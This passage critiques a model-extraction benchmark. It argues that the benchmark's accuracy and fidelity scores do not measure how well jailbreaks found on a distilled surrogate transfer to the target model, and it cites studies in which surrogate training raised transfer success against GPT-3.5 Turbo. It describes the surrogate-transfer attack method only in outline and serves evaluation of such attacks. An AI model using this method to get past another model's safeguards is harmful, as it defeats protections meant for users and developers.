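The benchmark did not test whether jailbreaks found on a surrogate worked on the target, so none of its results measures transfer. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, training a surrogate with 1,000 ordinary prompts more than doubled the success rate of jailbreaks transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo. With the same number of queries, the benchmark's copies seem to have barely improved in accuracy or fidelity. The two studies used different models, but a surrogate may well become more useful for attack without scoring much better on either measure, so these scores could be misleading substitutes for a transfer test.

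In a test slightly more relevant to an attacker, Liang and colleagues trained a Llama model on a target's answers to prompts from a safety dataset. An automatic toxicity score for its replies fell from 7.9 to 4.9 with plain training and to 3.6 with LoRD. The surrogate had picked up some of the target's restraint, but a toxicity score doesn't show which requests the surrogate would refuse.

Both of the benchmark's targets are open-weight models, which the researchers queried with no company classifiers, account checks or rate limits in place. Its largest query budget, 10,000, is about a fifth of what Angell and colleagues used and less than 0.05% of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators. The flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence of what a competitor gains from millions of answers.
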